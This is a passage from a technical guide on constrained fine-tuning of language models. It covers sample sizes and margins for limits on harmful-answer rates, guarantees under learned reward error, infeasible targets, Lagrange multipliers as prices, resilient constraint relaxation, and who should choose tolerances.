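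For a model whose true rate is at the middle of the band to pass about 95% of the time, the band has to extend two standard errors on each side. For a rate of 1%, the band runs from roughly 0.1% to 1.9% with 512 responses, and from 0.8% to 1.2% with 9,900. Rates near 50% need wider bands, because the standard error at 50% is five times as large as at 1% with the same number of responses. With 512 biographies, a band around an even split has to run from about 46% to 54%.

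For a graded feature, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, 512 responses give the average to within about 90 tokens, or two standard errors.

These figures apply to a single measurement. Training updates the multiplier over many batches, and the errors partly cancel. Twenty batches of 512 contain about 10,000 responses, so a small step size can keep the average closer to its target than a single batch can measure. But the policy changes between batches, so the pooled responses are weaker evidence about the final model than 10,000 fresh responses from it would be.

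The formula also assumes independent responses. In GRPO, a batch of 512 may consist of eight responses to each of 64 prompts. If each prompt always or never triggers the behaviour, the batch contains only 64 independent observations and the standard error at 1% is 1.24 points instead of 0.44. The actual standard error is usually between these two values, so a developer measuring an overall rate should prefer more prompts to more responses per prompt.

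### How much margin to leave

If the true limit is 1%, a developer who trains to exactly 1% will exceed it about half the time by chance. Training to a lower limit leaves a margin. The size of the margin depends on how many responses the final test will use and how confident the developer wants to be of passing.

In the table below, a model passes the test if its measured rate is so low that a model with a true rate of 1% would get a rate that low or lower at most 5% of the time. The last column gives the true rate at which a model has a 95% chance of passing.

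| Responses in the test | Standard error at 1% | Highest rate that passes | True rate needed to pass reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.44 points | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 2,000 | 0.22 points | 0.6% | 0.38% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 points | 0.83% | 0.70% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 points | 0.95% | 0.90% |

With 10,000 test responses, the developer should therefore train to a limit of about 0.7%. With only 512 responses, the model has to be about 14 times better than required before the test can reliably confirm that it meets the requirement. Collecting more test responses may be much better than losing helpfulness to such a strict limit.

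Repeated testing weakens the evidence. If a developer tests 20 independently trained models, each with a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. Successive checkpoints of one model resemble each other, so the chance is lower, but the developer should still retest the chosen checkpoint on fresh responses.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) note in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that the dual methods that adjust multipliers can converge to the right objective value and still produce a model that violates its constraints. Training to a stricter limit leaves a separate margin for this error, but the size of the margin has to come from experience with the method.

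None of these margins covers checker errors or a change in the prompts, such as the harder test scenes of the driving experiment in Case 2.

### Guarantees from a limited number of comparisons

A learned score adds another source of error because it comes from a limited number of human comparisons. Latham and Moharrami calculate the margin needed to allow for this error. They maximise one learned score with a KL penalty while keeping the average of a second score above a minimum. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be bounds on the largest errors in the two scores, chosen so that both bounds hold at once with high probability, such as 95%.

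Their conservative method raises the minimum by ε₂. If the estimated average clears the higher minimum, the true average must clear the original one, since it can't be lower than the estimate by more than ε₂. The method then finds the multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval. Compared with the best permitted policy, the policy it returns loses at most

min(2ε₁, ε₁²/(2β)) + 2R·ε₂ + search error

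Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and each step halves the search error. R is an upper bound on the multiplier, of the kind derived earlier. It equals the reduction in the objective under a known policy, divided by the amount by which that policy exceeds the raised minimum.

Suppose the known policy sacrifices 1 point of the objective and clears the original minimum by 0.5. If ε₂ = 0.1, the remaining margin is 0.4, so R is 2.5 and the term 2R·ε₂ is 0.5. If ε₂ = 0.4, the remaining margin is 0.1, so R is 10 and the term is 8. An error four times as large makes this term 16 times as large, because the extra safety margin also reduces the remaining margin, which raises R.

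Errors in the constrained score matter more than errors in the objective, because the effect of a small error in the objective is proportional to its square. Both kinds of error shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving ε₂ takes about four times as many comparisons. If safety is the constraint, a developer with money for more comparisons should probably spend it on the safety score first.

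The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- Each true score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response.
- The comparisons are independent and vary enough to determine the weights.
- The set of responses is finite, and the reference model gives each of them some probability.
- The method can calculate averages under the tilted policy exactly.

Latham and Moharrami describe the last of these as substantial for unrestricted text, where nobody can list the possible responses. They also note that the error bound doesn't automatically apply to the neural reward models that developers normally use. If the true score isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, some error may remain no matter how many comparisons people provide.

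The basic error bound can also be too loose to use, because it grows exponentially with B, the largest permitted size of the weights. In the experiment with 74,000 prompts, the fitted weights had a size of about 116. With B set to this value, the bound is just 232, the largest possible difference between two scores that lie between −116 and 116. The average scores in the experiment were between −1.9 and −0.6. The experiment also used a different rule for updating the multiplier, so it doesn't test the guarantee. For now, the theory is more useful for deciding where to collect more data than for calculating a margin.

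### When no policy meets every target

Targets that are achievable individually can be impossible to meet together. Suppose at least 40% of a model's biographies must be about artists, 40% about scientists and 30% about athletes, with one profession per biography. These shares add up to 110%, so every model falls short by at least 10 percentage points in total.

The problem shows up in the multipliers. Each rises by η times its shortfall, so their sum rises by at least 0.1η at every update. As all three grow, the model stops writing about anyone else, and training splits the missing 10 points equally among the three shares. The shares approach 36.7%, 36.7% and 26.7%, but the multipliers keep rising.

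The multiplier can rise even when the targets are achievable, as the driving experiment of Case 2 showed. While the shortfall keeps shrinking, the developer should wait. If it levels off above zero, training a model on the constraints without the main reward can help determine whether the targets are achievable. If that model can't meet the targets either, the main reward isn't the obstacle.

Uncertainty about the scores can make a feasible problem look infeasible. Latham and Moharrami's conservative method stops and reports failure if it can't find a policy that clears the raised minimum. They warn that the original constraint may still be feasible. The failure may only mean that ε₂ is too large, in which case more comparisons could help.

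### The multiplier as a price

When the targets are achievable, the final multiplier on a constraint is the gain in the objective per unit of relaxation. If the multiplier on a 1% limit for harmful responses is 40, raising the limit to 2% would increase the objective by about 0.4. If the multiplier is zero, relaxing the limit would not improve the objective.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) prove in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, for the full CMDP, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the constraint levels. Relaxing a constraint therefore has diminishing returns, and each further tightening lowers the reward by more than the last. In the biographies example from the section on Lagrange multipliers, drift rises nearly three times as fast per added percentage point of women at a target of 99% as at 50%, and nearly four times as fast at 99.9%.

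A constraint's multiplier accurately predicts the effect of changing the target only when the change is small. At a target of 50%, the multiplier of 2.53 predicts that lowering the target by 10 points would save 0.25 nats, but the actual saving is 0.23. The error can be much larger near the limit of what is possible. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) shows that the multiplier can grow without bound as a requirement approaches infeasibility.

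Multipliers on different constraints are comparable only after each is multiplied by a meaningful change in its limit. With a multiplier of 5 on the refusal rate, relaxing the limit by one percentage point improves the objective by 0.05. With a multiplier of 0.001 per token, allowing 100 more tokens improves it by 0.1, which is twice as much despite the far smaller multiplier. Some training methods also change the units. Constrained GRPO standardises each constraint term before weighting it, so its multipliers don't measure the gain per unit of the original limit.

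### Relaxing constraints at a stated cost

A developer who sees a high price may decide that the target was too strict. Resilient constrained learning makes this adjustment during training. Hounie and colleagues add a relaxation u ≥ 0 to each limit and a cost h(u) to the objective:

minimise E ℓ₀ + h(u) subject to E ℓ ≤ u

Here ℓ₀ is the loss on the main task, and the original constraint requires the average of ℓ to be at most zero. At the solution, the constraint's multiplier equals the derivative of the penalty for relaxing it, λ = h′(u). With h(u) = (α/2)·u², this gives u = λ/α. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses this formula to train networks in which each successive layer must reduce the loss. The relaxed pointwise constraints of Case 5 apply the same idea to each training example.

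During training, a violated constraint raises its multiplier λ, which raises the slack u. The larger u loosens the constraint until λ stops growing, so the multipliers no longer diverge when the set of targets is infeasible.

The constraint relaxes more when the target is harder to reach. Suppose at least half of a model's biographies must be about women, the loss measures drift from the reference model, and α = 20. A model that starts with 7.4% of its biographies about women ends at 39.5%, while one that starts at 30% ends at 46.5%. With α = 100, the first model ends at 47.6%.

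The developer still has to choose α to suit the size of the target or limit. A value of 20 is reasonable for a 50% target but not for a 1% limit, because a multiplier of 5 would relax that limit by 25 percentage points. Keeping the relaxation to 0.1 points at the same multiplier requires α = 5,000.

The quadratic penalty on the relaxation u has zero slope at u = 0, so a small relaxation adds almost nothing to the objective, and training loosens every constraint that has a positive Lagrange multiplier. A 1% limit that affects the model at all will therefore end up above 1%. Adding a linear term, as in h(u) = γ·u + (α/2)·u², prevents this, and the limit holds exactly until its multiplier exceeds γ. With the linear term alone, the method is equivalent to penalizing violations with a fixed weight γ while the requirement is violated.

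Hounie and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not language models. In one experiment, a classifier for handwritten digits also had to perform well on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits. On data with shifted digits, accuracy was 94.6% without constraints, 93.7% with strict ones and 95.2% with resilient ones. The strict version did worse than the unconstrained one, probably because some requirements didn't suit the data. The resilient version relaxed those requirements the most.

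A second experiment used data divided among many clients, such as separate institutions that share a model but not their records. The constraint kept each client's loss close to the average, and was hardest to satisfy for the clients with the most examples of rare classes. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared clients at the same rank. Across four settings, relaxing the constraint improved accuracy at 77% to 94% of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points. The largest drops in accuracy were between 9.1 and 23.3 points.

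Hounie and colleagues intended for a few outliers to lose so that most clients gain. But the constraint was meant to stop the model from serving some clients much worse than others, and the method relaxes it most for the clients who are hardest to serve.

Ding and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning and prove that two algorithms converge for problems with a finite number of states and actions. They recommend the method when nobody knows suitable limits before training, such as when dividing a budget among many users.

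### Who sets the tolerance

A tolerance combines an allowance for measurement error with a judgement about how much of a behaviour is acceptable. An engineer can calculate the allowance from the sample size, but can't derive the judgement from the training data. If a model receives a million harmful requests a day, raising the permitted rate of harmful answers from 1% to 1.1% allows 1,000 more of them each day, and no formula determines whether the extra helpfulness is worth it.

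The person who configures the training run often makes this judgement by default. Leaving it to the developer has some merit, because the developer knows the trade-offs of each limit and can see when a target is impossible. But the developer also gains from a more helpful product, while the harm may fall on people who never use it. Latham and Moharrami say that setting a minimum for a protected group requires preferences from an identified group and a justified threshold. Asking the group to compare responses provides the preferences but not the threshold, since a comparison doesn't show how much harm people would accept.

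It would be better for the developer to train models at several limits and report how much performance is lost at each, and for representatives of the people affected to choose among them. An outsider can judge a choice between 0.5% and 2% of harmful answers more easily than one between cost scores of −3 and −5, which is another reason to prefer rates to learned scores. The people affected may disagree, because users who want fewer refusals have different interests from people at risk from harmful answers. A survey of users alone would therefore favour a looser limit on harm.

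The developer can then subtract the statistical margin from the chosen limit to get the training limit, and publish both. If the published limit is 1% and the training limit is 0.7%, readers can see that the difference of 0.3 percentage points allows for error, not for more harm. Automatic relaxation suits a target that began as a guess, such as an average length. It doesn't suit a limit that protects people, because the limit would loosen most where protecting them most reduces performance on the main training objective.
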